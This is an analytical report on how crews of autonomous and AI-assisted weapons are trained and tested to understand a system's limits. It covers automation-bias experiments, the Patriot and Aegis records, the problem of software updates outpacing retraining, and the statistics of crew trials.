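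Few of these participants were soldiers. In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) gave a target identification task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public from nine countries. Participants identified a target, received advice from an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. The cadets' trust in the algorithm was better calibrated. The comparison cannot establish why, because the cadets had volunteered and differ from the public in more than their military education. But it suggests that experiments on the public may exaggerate how badly future officers would handle such advice.

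Researchers can also misread real cases of over- and under-reliance. Kahn and colleagues write that the Vincennes crew rejected a correct output from Aegis, whereas Puscas attributes the shootdown partly to too much trust in Aegis and partly to a poor display. Neither account fully fits the tapes, because an operator had supplied the F-14 label and the consoles showed the aircraft climbing.

### Time pressure and lost communications

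Participants in most of these experiments could look at the display for as long as they needed. Puscas warns that in combat some explanation tools may add to an operator's workload, for instance when the operator has only seconds to review an explanation. She distinguishes explanations, which concern what a system has already done, from displays that show what it is doing now. The live display is probably more valuable during an operation. Explanations are more useful afterwards, when there is time to review the attack, and may improve the crew's mental model before the next one.

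Time pressure also limits the use of the measures that worked best in the laboratory. A Patriot crew with ten seconds to veto a launch can't form its own view before seeing the machine's recommendation, so it has to do any such thinking before the attack.

Most of the time, supervision has the opposite problem because nothing happens. Hawley's doubts about long periods of watching apply here, and the more reliable the system, the less likely people are to notice when it fails. Designers have proposed prompting operators to check the system's status and giving them tasks such as searching the image for particular objects. Endsley told Puscas that operators need meaningful work, and a prompt that a tired person dismisses without reading would not provide it.

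A display can also shift blame onto the operator. Puscas notes that a fully transparent system might leave the operator entirely responsible for an error. Suppose the munition's screen showed a low confidence score for two seconds among a dozen other numbers, and the operator let the dive continue. An investigator could say she had been warned, although nobody could have read and weighed the score in that time. The designers should have to show that a typical crew can use the information in the time available.

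Ordinary office software rarely has to handle lost communications, but an enemy may jam a weapon's link, or the munition may fly behind a hill. Puscas mentions a US Air Force proposal under which a system could take over more functions when its operator loses the connection. The operator would need to know in advance what the weapon will do, because the interface could no longer show her.

A delayed picture may be worse than none. A vehicle travelling at 60 kilometres an hour moves about 330 metres in 20 seconds, so an operator relying on an old image may approve a strike on a road that has since filled with other traffic. The interface should therefore show how old its picture is. It should also show, before launch, whether the munition will return, keep circling or continue to attack if the link fails. If it will continue to attack, the crew has to assess every strike it might make without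 them before launch, because no display can help once the link has gone.

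## Studies of training

Once a crew loses its link to a munition, the crew can rely only on what it knew at launch, and most of that has to come from training. Training covers at least four things, and a crew can be good at one and bad at the others.

Training in procedures teaches the steps of operating a weapon, such as realigning a Tor vehicle after a move. Training in a weapon's limits teaches when and how it fails, such as the invented munition selecting 8% of civilian vehicles at dusk. Training in spotting failures lets operators practice noticing when the machine has just made a mistake. Training in when not to use a weapon prepares a commander to turn down a mission. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had been well trained in procedures but not in Patriot's limits.

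The ICRC holds that the legal judgement is made when a weapon is activated, so its argument depends mostly on users knowing the weapon's limits and when not to use it. Psychologists have been running experiments on how people spot failures for longer than on whether they know a system's limits.

### Meeting failures before relying on a machine

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (2008), Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people watch an automated aid more carefully if it has already failed them. They had 24 engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life support system, and later excluded one who had not followed the instructions. When a fault occurred, the aid raised an alarm, named the cause and listed the steps to repair it. The students could check its work by calling up tank levels, gas flows and other readings.

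The students spent one session of up to four hours learning to find and repair faults by hand. On another day they trained with the aid for an hour, during which ten faults occurred. The researchers warned everyone that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For about half of the students, the aid worked perfectly during training. For the others, it raised no alarm for two of the ten faults, and the experimenter made sure they noticed.

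All participants then worked with the aid for 100 minutes, during which 14 more faults occurred. The aid missed the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Warned only | Warned, and met two missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings called up per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first missed alarm | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second missed alarm | 22% | 18% |
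| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About three quarters | About three quarters |

Judging from the percentages, each group had only about ten students, so the exact figures are rough. The difference at the first missed alarm is still striking, because both groups had heard the warning. If a state followed a recommendation to train crews in a weapon's "limitations" by warning them that it sometimes fails, their behaviour would probably change very little. A warning that specified what the aid tended to miss might have worked better, but the experiment did not test one.

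By the second missed alarm the groups no longer differed, because the students who had only heard the warning had now seen the aid fail. The training therefore made a difference mainly at the first failure, which with a weapon may be a strike on civilians.

The training did not help students reject the wrong diagnosis. Most of those who followed it had skipped some of the readings they needed to check it. However, one in five had called up every reading that proved the aid wrong and still followed its diagnosis. Similarly, an operator on the Vincennes reported that an aircraft was descending when his console would have shown it climbing.

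In an earlier experiment by Manzey and colleagues, in 2006, the aid gave wrong diagnoses during training instead of failing to raise alarms. The result was also reversed, as participants later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly but did not check more often when it was silent. People seem to learn to distrust the particular function that failed. A crew for the invented munition that has practised with tanks the classifier overlooked will therefore watch for overlooked tanks. Labelling a bus as a tank matters more legally, so the crew would need practice with that error.

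The 2008 study does not show how long the lesson lasts, because it tested participants on the day they trained. The training also included far more failures than a crew should meet in service. The system failed to announce two faults in ten, whereas a good classifier might be wrong about one contact in several hundred. After weeks of correct labels, a crew could easily return to its earlier habits, although Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey found in *Misuse of automation* that failures influence people's behaviour more strongly than smooth running does. Refresher exercises with planted errors would be an obvious remedy, but an armed force would have to test how often crews need them.

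Raja Parasuraman and Manzey concluded in their 2010 review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, that automation bias affects experts as well as beginners and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". The experiments partly support this conclusion. Students who experienced automation failures in training checked more, but three quarters of them still accepted the wrong diagnosis. Training can reduce over-reliance, but a state should not count on it to eliminate the problem.

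### Teaching a learned system's errors by example

The researchers chose where the life support aid failed, so the students had no pattern to learn. A course on a machine-learned component would ideally teach where its errors cluster. In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021) designed such a course for an AI that answers questions about Wikipedia passages.

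The training software chose nine questions to represent the topics on which trainees most needed to learn when to rely on the AI. Trainees answered each question or handed it to the AI, then learned whether they and the AI were each right. They then saw two more examples, one from just inside the topic area and one from just outside, and wrote down a rule. A correct rule might be "the AI is bad at soccer". Finally, trainees took a test of 15 new questions without feedback.

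The researchers recruited 150 workers through Mechanical Turk and put 50 in each of three groups. One group took this course. Another took a course that used highlights from LIME, the explanation technique described in the previous section. The third took no course but, unlike the other two, could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

| | Course with contrasting examples | Course with LIME highlights | No course, but saw the AI's answers |
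|---|---|---|---|
| Score out of 100 | 58.2 | 52.9 | 57.6 |
| Workers who wrote the correct rules | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | – |

The scores measure how closely the submitted answers matched the correct ones. The course roughly made up for not seeing the AI's answers. The 25 trainees who wrote accurate rules scored 62.8 and the other 25 scored 53.5, but the first group may have been better readers already. Some of the unsuccessful trainees generalized too far, writing for instance that the AI was good at "people" when the examples had been about musicians.

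Even the successful trainees did not always follow their own rules. They scored 73.9 on questions they answered themselves and 53.4 on those they handed to the AI. Knowing a system's limits and acting on that knowledge are therefore partly separate skills, and most courses on a weapon's limits would probably teach only the first.

The conditions were also easier than any crew's. The trainees took the test straight after the course, and their rules stayed on the screen, so they had nothing to remember. The AI was invented for the study, and it always succeeded on some topics and always failed on others. The researchers had first examined a leading real model and found "only few and small regions" of error, which would have been hard to teach. Engineers who improve a classifier may also find its remaining errors hard to teach, because those errors often have no simple description.

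Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) repeated the idea with real models in *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*. Their software searched for kinds of cases where people relied on the AI when they shouldn't or ignored it when it was right, and a language model described each kind in words. People who learned these descriptions before looking for traffic lights in poor-quality road images did 5.2% better with the AI's help than people who had not. This task is much closer to a munition crew's work than answering questions about Wikipedia. On multiple-choice questions, the same kind of training had no effect, and showing the advice without the training made results worse.

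Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, investigated why the course had failed on those questions. They used two measures to judge whether a pattern of errors is worth teaching. Coverage is the share of all the system's errors that fit the pattern. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers within the pattern divided by the number of right ones.

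Suppose a classifier labels 100 vehicles and gets ten wrong. Twenty of the vehicles are under camouflage netting, and eight of the errors are among them. The pattern "netting" then has a coverage of 80% (8 of 10 errors) and an error ratio of 0.67 (8 errors divided by 12 correct labels). A crew that checked every netted vehicle would catch eight of the ten errors with 20 checks. If only one of the errors were among the netted vehicles, the same 20 checks would catch one of the ten.

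Stringham and colleagues looked for patterns in which the model was wrong at least one time in three (an error ratio of at least 0.5). On a set of school mathematics problems, GPT-3.5-turbo had five such patterns, which covered 37.6% of its errors. GPT-4o, a stronger model, had one, which covered 11.2%. Someone who had learned only that pattern would have had no warning of nearly nine in ten of GPT-4o's errors. Software that automatically searches for such patterns had mixed success in finding the known ones, so a course based on its results could also teach a pattern that doesn't exist.

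Stringham and colleagues also measured success differently. Earlier studies had measured how often the person and the model together got the right answer, while this one measured whether people could anticipate when the model would fail. By that measure, teaching helped. The results differ because a person may know not to trust the model on a question and still be unable to answer it.

For a weapon, the ability to anticipate failure is probably the more useful measure. If the crew of the invented munition can tell that the classifier is likely to be wrong at dusk, it can decline to launch without having to identify every vehicle. People in most of these experiments did not have that option. Declining is also risky, since the vehicle might be a rocket launcher about to fire on the crew's own side, but the crew can weigh that risk only if it knows how unreliable the classifier is.

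Reading about a system and practising with it also seem to teach different things. *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) describes an experiment in which 60 people did a fast-paced reconnaissance task with an AI partner. Some first read documentation, some trained alongside the AI, and some had no preparation. Both prepared groups worked out sophisticated strategies sooner than the unprepared group. Those who had practised learned much of what the documents contained by watching the AI, and were more willing to take risks, but they reported a weaker understanding of its internal processes. The researchers recommend combining documents, structured training and free experimentation. The greater willingness to take risks is a reason to give weapon crews documents as well as practice, since documents can list conditions that the crew never met in training.

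### A little knowledge of AI

An armed force might hope that a general education in AI for everyone could replace teaching each system's weaknesses. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) used a survey of 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan, to examine how general knowledge of AI affects people's use of advice.

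Participants had to decide from the shape of an aircraft's wings and tail whether it belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they had seven or ten seconds to judge each of ten partly hidden aircraft. In most rounds, an AI algorithm or a human analyst then gave an opinion, which could be right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described some advisers as extensively tested and others as still being tested.

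Horowitz and Kahn combined quiz answers, use of AI products, programming experience and familiarity with the subject into an index of each person's background in AI. They estimated that people with the lowest background changed their answers after the algorithm's advice 20% of the time. The rate was 25% for people with a moderate background and 16% for those at the top of the index.

They explain the rise and fall with the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject are overconfident about it. People who know nothing about AI tend to be wary of it, while those who know a little have mostly heard about or seen its successes. If a classifier is right 90% of the time, 59% of the people who watch it label five vehicles will see no mistakes (0.9 to the power of five), so they won't learn where it fails. A short demonstration for soldiers could have this effect, particularly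 if the manufacturer chooses the examples.

The evidence for this explanation has gaps. The 25% counts changes of answer whether the advice was right or wrong, so it includes people who sensibly corrected a mistake. Only 25 participants answered both quiz questions correctly, so the top of the curve rests on few people with real expertise. One result does suggest better judgement among the well informed. Among people who had done badly in practice, use of the algorithm's advice became more accurate as AI background rose, from about 50% to nearly 70%. But Horowitz and Kahn did not train anyone. People who already knew a lot about AI may differ from others in many ways, and a course might not make a novice behave like them.

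The West Point study described in the previous section used the same aircraft task in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared the cadets with people from the nine-country survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. Cadets abandoned their own answer for the algorithm's wrong advice in 3.9% of the trials analysed, against 9.0% for the comparison group. They rejected correct advice about as often as that group (44.4% against 45.1%). If the cadets' education explains the first difference, it did not also make them more likely to accept correct advice.

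West Point teaches all its cadets to work with AI tools, and its theme for the 2024–25 academic year was "The Human and the Machine". It also gives them military training, which could matter just as much. Cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly in practice, compared with 52% for the public, so many may have held to their answers because they were good at the task. The difference between the groups remained after the researchers controlled for practice scores, age, sex and background in AI. But the public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became common, and all the cadets received the teaching, so the study cannot show what effect the teaching had.

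Cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the adviser was extensively tested as when it was still being tested (8.5% against 4.6%), while the comparison group hardly distinguished between the two. This result is closer to what a commander needs, because a large part of deciding when not to use a system is paying attention to how well it has been tested. The cadets still needed someone to tell them about the testing, as did the crew that knew only "90% detection".

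### Patriot and Aegis

The US Army and Navy have trained crews on similar automated air defences for decades. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) compared how the Army uses Patriot and the Navy uses Aegis in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Both systems can leave identification to a person or do it automatically. They can also propose targets for a person to engage, or fire unless a person intervenes. The report attributes the main differences in use to doctrine, staffing and training.

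| | Patriot (Army) | Aegis (Navy) |
|---|---|---|
| Usual role of automation | Guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default | Doctrine prefers decisions by people |
| Identifying aircraft | Automatic identification is a single mode | Commanders can switch on several identification rules separately, and a team of sailors can also identify tracks by hand |
| Training | Rote drills, with little practice in judgement | Manuals warn that equipment may be faulty |

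Kahn and colleagues conclude that the Army had built in a bias towards trusting the machine, while the Navy had built in a bias towards trusting people. They do not claim that the Navy's approach is safe, since the Vincennes used Aegis. Hawley, the Army psychologist, had reached a similar view of Patriot and wanted crews to practise judging ambiguous situations instead of repeating drills. The Army revised its training after crews fell short in the 2006 test, but the 2024 report gives no later results to show how much they improved.

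The manual that the report quotes as evidence for the Navy's training dates from 1991, three years after Vincennes shot down the airliner, so it cannot show what that crew had learned. Its advice is also mixed. It tells sailors that a missing IFF reply may mean only that the equipment is broken, which is good training in a system's limits, but it then says that if time is short, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". A Patriot crew that followed this rule in 2003 would still have fired on the Tornado that gave no IFF reply.

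A comparison of two services cannot separate the effect of training from the other differences between them. Patriot's main task in 2003 was to stop ballistic missiles, which leave a crew very little time, and its doctrine reflected that. A warship has more people to share the work of identifying an aircraft. There have been too few accidents to rank the two approaches.

Two organisations with similar machines chose to prepare their crews differently, so the technology did not dictate the training, and a state cannot blame a crew's poor preparation on the weapon. The comparison is weaker evidence about weapons with learned components. ARI's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from an American policy group, points out that Aegis and Patriot follow fixed rules whose results engineers can trace. Instructors teaching crews to use a learned classifier have to depend on the kind of search that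 Stringham and colleagues found unreliable.

### When software changes faster than crews can retrain

The teaching in these studies concerns one version of a system. Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag note that a person's mental model has to change whenever the AI does, and the patterns that Stringham and colleagues found differed from model to model. According to Acheson, a few observers at the January 2026 online consultation on the draft elements warned that developers update AI systems continuously, and wanted the text to require new training and technical support after modifications. Some also objected that the draft only recommended training.

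Kahn and colleagues give two civilian examples of software changes that users were not adequately trained on or told about. In December 2023 Tesla recalled two million cars because drivers could misuse a steering feature, and corrected it with an over-the-air software update. Drivers received no training, only a written summary that they could ignore. Boeing added software called MCAS to its 737 Max to help keep the aircraft stable, but did not explain it well to pilots. Two of the aircraft crashed, in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. American investigators found that the pilots had not reacted as Boeing's safety assessment assumed. The crews were professionals with thorough training in the earlier aircraft, but their general competence did not make up for missing information about the change.

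Suppose a developer releases a new version of a munition's classifier every four weeks, and each crew installs it at once. If retraining takes three weeks to reach every crew, the last crews trained understand the version they are using for only one week in four. If it takes five weeks, those crews never understand the version they are using, because the next one arrives before they have finished retraining.

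The force could instead install a version only after its crews have trained on it. With releases every four weeks and retraining that takes five, it would have to skip every second version, and the software in use would be between five and 13 weeks old. The crews would always understand their weapon, but the software might no longer suit the battlefield. If the enemy changes its camouflage every few weeks, an old classifier could make more mistakes with a well-trained crew than a new one would with a crew that has hardly seen it. The update experiments described earlier suggest the opposite could also happen, because a more accurate version can lead people into errors they used to avoid.

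Crews need not retrain from the beginning after each update. If the developer lists the kinds of cases that the new version gets wrong and the old one got right, crews can practise on those, perhaps in an afternoon. An update that only corrects a fault in the battery display should need just a note. The developer should not decide alone which updates require practice, because it wants customers to install them quickly.

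Until crews have retrained on an updated weapon, a commander can restrict it to settings where its errors matter least, such as an empty stretch of sea. This works only if the restrictions are based on tests of the new version and crews know that the software has changed. A crew that knows it has version 4 but trained on version 3 can ask what its training missed or decline to launch. A crew that doesn't know its munition updated itself overnight has no reason to hesitate. Showing the version number on the launch screen, and adopting a rule that ties a crew's authorisation to that number, would be a simple safeguard.

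The observers' proposal would have gone further than the text that states adopted in September. An armed force could claim to satisfy the adopted text by sending out a technical note with each update.

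## Testing whether operators understand a weapon

A signed receipt for a technical note proves only that a crew received it. Someone has to watch the crew apply the note to cases it does not describe before concluding that the crew understands the weapon.

Commanders and legal reviewers need test results for different purposes. A commander needs to know whether a specific crew, using the software version now installed, can foresee what the munition will do on its next mission. A reviewer is approving a type of weapon, so she needs to know whether ordinary crews, including future ones, can do this after standard training. Excellent results from one crew may satisfy its commander but give the reviewer little evidence about other crews.

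Both should also see how well the engineers do on the same questions, because training can help only where the engineers forecast correctly and the crew does not. (Whether a model's explanation of an output matches its internal workings is a separate question, which tests of people cannot answer.)

### Forecasting what the weapon will do

The most direct test is to present a crew with a scenario it has never seen, ask what the weapon will strike, and compare the answer with what the weapon's software does in the same scenario. According to the ICRC, the law requires users to be able to do something close to this. Bruun (2024), in *Towards a Two-Tiered Approach to Regulation of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, similarly defines human agency as the ability to reasonably anticipate and control a weapon's behaviour and effects. Her study describes an exercise that SIPRI held in January 2024, in which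 experts discussed what limits should apply to two imaginary loitering munitions as the circumstances of use varied. Scenarios helped because states find it hard to agree on limits in the abstract. A crew's understanding is also hard to judge that way, and a similar set of scenarios could be used to test it.

A crew can get a high score on the forecasts without knowing anything about the weapon. If the munition would select a civilian vehicle in six of 60 scenarios, a crew that always forecasts "no errors" is right 90% of the time. Testers therefore have to report results for the scenarios with errors separately, where this crew scores zero. They also have to decide in advance how close a forecast must be to count as correct. For the invented mission at dusk, where the expected number of wrong selections is four, they might accept any answer from two to eight.

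A crew can forecast a weapon's behavior correctly for the wrong reason. If a munition fails at dusk because of low light but the crew thinks the cold affects its sensor, the crew will do well on dusk scenarios and badly on a dark, warm afternoon. A correct forecast in a tabletop exercise also does not show that the crew would act on it.

### Freezing the exercise

Mica Endsley, whose theory of situation awareness underlies Chen's model of transparency, developed the best-known test of what operators know during a task, the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. Testers stop a simulation at random moments, blank the screens, question the operators, and compare their answers with the simulator's record. For the munition, they might ask which vehicle it is tracking, whether the light is within the tested range, and what it will do in the next 30 seconds if nobody intervenes.

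This method could expose the errors behind several of the shootdowns. An operator on a simulated Vincennes would have to say whether the aircraft was climbing or descending, and a Patriot officer would have to say what would happen if the launchers were switched to ready.

Endsley reported in 1995 that people in air combat simulations could still answer questions several minutes after the simulation was frozen, and that the interruptions did not noticeably affect their performance. Critics object that the method tests memory. An operator who knows where to find an altitude on the screen may not remember it, and would score badly despite doing the job well. Some researchers therefore ask questions while the exercise continues and the screens stay on, and time the answers, though this gives the operator extra work.

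Answers to questions about the current situation also provide little evidence of what a commander knew before launch. An operator may know which vehicle the munition is tracking without knowing that the munition mistakes irrigation pipes for gun barrels.

### Asking for the weapon's limits

Testers can ask users to describe when the weapon goes wrong. This takes little effort and reveals false beliefs that a score would not, such as the belief that "90% detection" means one wrong selection in ten. To make the grading fair, two people who do not know the users could mark the answers against a list that the engineers wrote beforehand.

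However, a crew can memorise such a list. In the question-answering experiment by Mozannar and colleagues, trainees who had written the correct rules about the AI did not always follow them. Conversely, an experienced operator may sense that a scene is wrong without being able to say why. A crew can also get full marks without knowing about a weakness that the engineers missed.

### Scoring decisions not to use the weapon

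In the fourth measure, testers offer crews a series of missions and record which ones they decline. Suppose that 10 of 40 missions are unsuitable for the munition. One crew declines all 40, so it avoids every unsuitable mission but carries out none of the suitable ones. Another declines eight of the unsuitable missions (80%) and three of the suitable ones (10%). Testers need both rates to compare the crews.

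Each mission needs a clear right answer, so lawyers and experienced commanders should agree on it before the trial, and testers should drop any mission on which those experts disagree. Declining a strike must also sometimes have a bad result, such as a rocket launcher escaping, or crews will learn that refusing is always safe. Even a careful exercise will probably not reproduce the pressure from a superior who wants the strike.

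A crew that correctly refuses a mission may know why it is unsuitable or may only be obeying the instruction "not at dusk". Testers could find out which by adding a mission on a dark afternoon or by also asking the crew for a forecast.

### Running the trial

A trial of the invented munition could run as follows.

1. The legal reviewer, a commander and the testers write down the questions, the scoring rules and the pass mark before any crew takes part.
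2. The testers draw crews at random from the units that will use the munition, and include the commanders who choose its missions. The crews have taken the normal course, with the normal manuals. Volunteers and the manufacturer's staff would probably do better. For cybersecurity, the Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.89, Test and Evaluation* (2023) requires operational tests to include representative users in an operationally representative environment.
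3. People who did not teach the course write the scenarios and keep them from instructors and developers. Most fall within the conditions of use, with enough at dusk to score separately. Others fall outside, such as snow or an unfamiliar kind of lorry, and there the right response is to recognise that no test supports a forecast.
4. The testers run the current software on every scenario, repeatedly if its behaviour varies, to establish the right answers. Engineers make their own forecasts without seeing the results.
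5. The crews work through the scenarios with the time, sleep and information they would have in the field, and get no feedback until the end. For a weapon that the crew supervises, the testers also time interventions. If a dive lasts eight seconds and an operator needs twelve to spot the wrong target and abort, that counts as a failure. In its 2019 study the ICRC lists situational awareness, enough time and a mechanism for intervening as the requirements for supervision, and an operator can have two of them and still not stop the weapon.
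6. The testers report the results for each condition as well as the average, next to the engineers' forecasts.
7. They repeat the trial with new scenarios after a delay. Some crews should sit their first test only after, say, three months, because an earlier test would itself refresh their knowledge. They also repeat it after each software update.

If a weapon were updated every four weeks, repeating a 59-scenario trial after each update would mean running 767 scenarios a year. To reduce this burden, a shorter retest could focus on the errors that the update introduced, with a full trial perhaps once a year.

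### The number of trials

Suppose a crew forecasts correctly in all 59 independent trials. If its true success rate were 95%, the chance of a perfect score would be 0.95 to the power 59, or about 0.048, and at any lower rate it would be smaller still. The testers can therefore claim with 95% confidence that the true rate is at least 95%. With 58 trials, the chance would be 0.051, just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

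In general, the testers need the smallest whole number *n* for which the required rate raised to the power *n* is at most 0.05.

| Success rate to demonstrate | Trials needed, with no mistakes | Chance that a crew with a true rate of 99% gets a perfect score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29 | 75% |
| 95% | 59 | 55% |
| 99% | 299 | 5% |
| 99.9% | 2,995 | Practically none |

The last column shows the drawback of allowing no mistakes. A very good crew, right 99 times in 100, would still fail the 59-trial test almost half the time. An armed force that kept failing good crews would be tempted to make the scenarios easier. It would do better to plan a longer test that allows one mistake. One mistake in 93 trials is also enough to show, with 95% confidence, that a crew is right at least 95% of the time, and the very good crew would pass this test about three times in four. The testers must choose this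 rule beforehand, because adding trials after a failure until the crew passes would make the confidence figure false.

No legal rule sets the threshold at 95%. A crew that meets it still misjudges one mission in 20. That may be tolerable if the crew expects the weapon to select one wrong target and it selects none, but not if the crew expects none and it selects four. The ICRC's standard of a "reasonable degree of certainty" is not numerical, so the reviewer has to choose a threshold and justify it.

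### Why one crew is not enough

The arithmetic assumes that trials are independent, meaning that the result of one does not make the result of another more likely. Repeated trials with one crew are not independent, because the crew brings the same mental model to each.

Suppose that one crew in five missed the lesson on poor light, and that these crews misjudge every dusk scenario while the others get every one right. If testers draw a single crew and give it 59 dusk scenarios, they have a four in five chance of drawing an informed crew, recording a perfect score and concluding that crews understand the munition at dusk. If they instead give one dusk scenario to each of 59 crews, the chance that all of them are informed is 0.8 to the power 59, about two in a million. With ten crews and six scenarios each, the chance is 0.8 to the power ten, or 11%, although the number of trials is almost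 the same.

Statisticians make a rough correction by dividing the number of trials by 1 + (*k* − 1)*r*, where *k* is the number of trials per crew and *r* measures how alike one crew's results are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). For ten crews with six trials each and an *r* of 0.5, the divisor is 3.5, so the 60 trials count as about 17 independent ones. The reviewer would need about 35 crews to reach the equivalent of 59 independent trials. If every crew scores perfectly, the testers can't estimate *r* from the results, so they need a value from earlier trials or have to assume a cautious one.

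Some armed forces will not have 35 crews. A force with 20 could test all of them, and would then not need to generalise to untested crews until people leave and new ones join. A commander who cares only about her own crew can learn a good deal from 59 trials with it, provided that the scenarios differ enough, because ten versions of the same road at dusk provide little more evidence than one.

Testers need to choose scenarios as carefully as crews. If 5% of the scenarios in a library take place at dusk and the testers pick 59 at random, the chance of including no dusk scenarios is again about 5%, and a typical sample would contain only about three. Testers therefore have to set the number of trials for each condition, and a 95% claim for dusk needs 59 independent dusk trials.

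### An enemy who changes tactics

Statistical confidence extends only to situations like those the testers sampled. An enemy will seek out new situations in which the weapon and its crew do badly. If enemy troops begin fixing long pipes to captured buses a month after the trial, the 59 correct forecasts from the trial don't show how the crew will judge such a bus.

Larger test samples would still leave many conditions untested. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) estimates that weather, terrain, background clutter, enemy actions and other factors could combine into billions or trillions of conditions. It recommends software that searches for conditions where a small change sharply alters a system's behaviour. This would help testers find hard scenarios, but the software can search only the conditions included in the simulation.

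Testers can add a team that plays the enemy and tries to fool both the munition and the crew. This tests whether the crew notices that something has changed, which is probably the most useful thing to know about how it responds to new tactics. But the trial shows only that the crew can cope with the tactics that team thought of. The reviewer can limit the remaining risk by setting an expiry date on the result and requiring a new trial when the enemy's behaviour changes.

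### Official guidance on testing people with weapons

The United States has the most specific published rules of the three. CSIAC (2025), a US defence information centre, explains that the defence department's instructions and manuals set out what testers must do, and its guidebooks describe how to do it.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational tests of autonomous systems and systems that use AI. It requires testers to evaluate how well users can "predict and interpret actions" of the system, including when the system leaves its expected performance envelope. They must also evaluate whether users can recognise and react to unexpected behaviour, and whether their instructions are good enough. This is very close to a test of understanding in the sense used here, and the manual keeps it separate from measures of the system's accuracy. It also calls for data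 on changes in performance after a model update.

The manual sets no minimum number of crews or trials and no passing score for a crew. Its list for the human side includes forecasts and reactions to surprises, but not decisions to refuse a mission. The manual focuses on supervised learning, the method behind the image classifiers discussed here, and excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. The renamed Department of War's *DoW Manuals & Publications* still listed the manual in July 2026 with no recorded change.

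The Department of Defense's 2025 guidebook advises testers at the development stage to measure what operators perceive, comprehend and project, which are Endsley's three levels of situation awareness, and to vary operators' stress, workload and fatigue. It says the department's measures for people working with autonomous systems are "not yet comprehensive or mature", and warns that the methods assume people respond in predictable ways, which may not hold under stress.

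For systems that a person supervises, the guidebook recommends testing how well that person responds to alerts. For systems that act without human intervention, it focuses on testing whether the system operates reliably within the commander's intent. This leaves a gap for autonomous weapons, because the user's forecast before launch matters most when nobody can intervene afterward, but the guidebook's advice for these systems is mainly about testing the machine.

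GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, has recommended that the department's test policies require continuing input from the people who will use a weapon. Such input could reveal confusing displays early, but asking users for their views does not test what they know. The rules may also change, because a presidential memo in June ordered an updated version of the directive on autonomous weapons, according to AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026).

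The UK Ministry of Defence's instructions, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), or JSP 936, cover assurance, the evidence that a system meets its requirements, according to AGORA's summary, *JSP 936 V1.1 Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence (UK MoD)*. Because understanding is one of their principles, the instructions seem to call for evidence about the relevant people as well as the machine. The second part, a toolkit for assessing ethical risks, was not publicly available in 2025, according to *Supporting Resources*, a page for project teams developed with the ministry's laboratory. Outsiders therefore could not check what evidence about operators the toolkit calls for.

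NATO mainly coordinates, because its members buy and approve most of their own weapons. Its 2024 AI strategy calls for an alliance-wide arrangement for testing and evaluating AI systems. A NATO research group also spent four years studying human control of military AI, and work based on its findings looks at how to apply that control throughout a system's life. This research could inform a common test of whether crews understand a weapon, but it does not oblige any member to run one.

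### Legal reviews

It is unclear whether any state tests users' understanding as part of a legal review, because states seldom publish their reviews and Additional Protocol I does not require them to. A reviewer could use results from operational tests instead of running her own. Operational tests conducted under the American manual should produce some of the right data, but the manual does not require lawyers to consider the results.

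A reviewer has to assess a weapon's normal or expected use, and that includes use by ordinary crews. She might object that crews are the responsibility of those who train them. It is true that one poorly trained crew does not make a munition unlawful by nature. But if 30 of 35 crews cannot say what the munition will do at dusk, its expected use at dusk includes many launches by people who do not know what they may hit. She could then limit its use at dusk to crews that have passed the trial.
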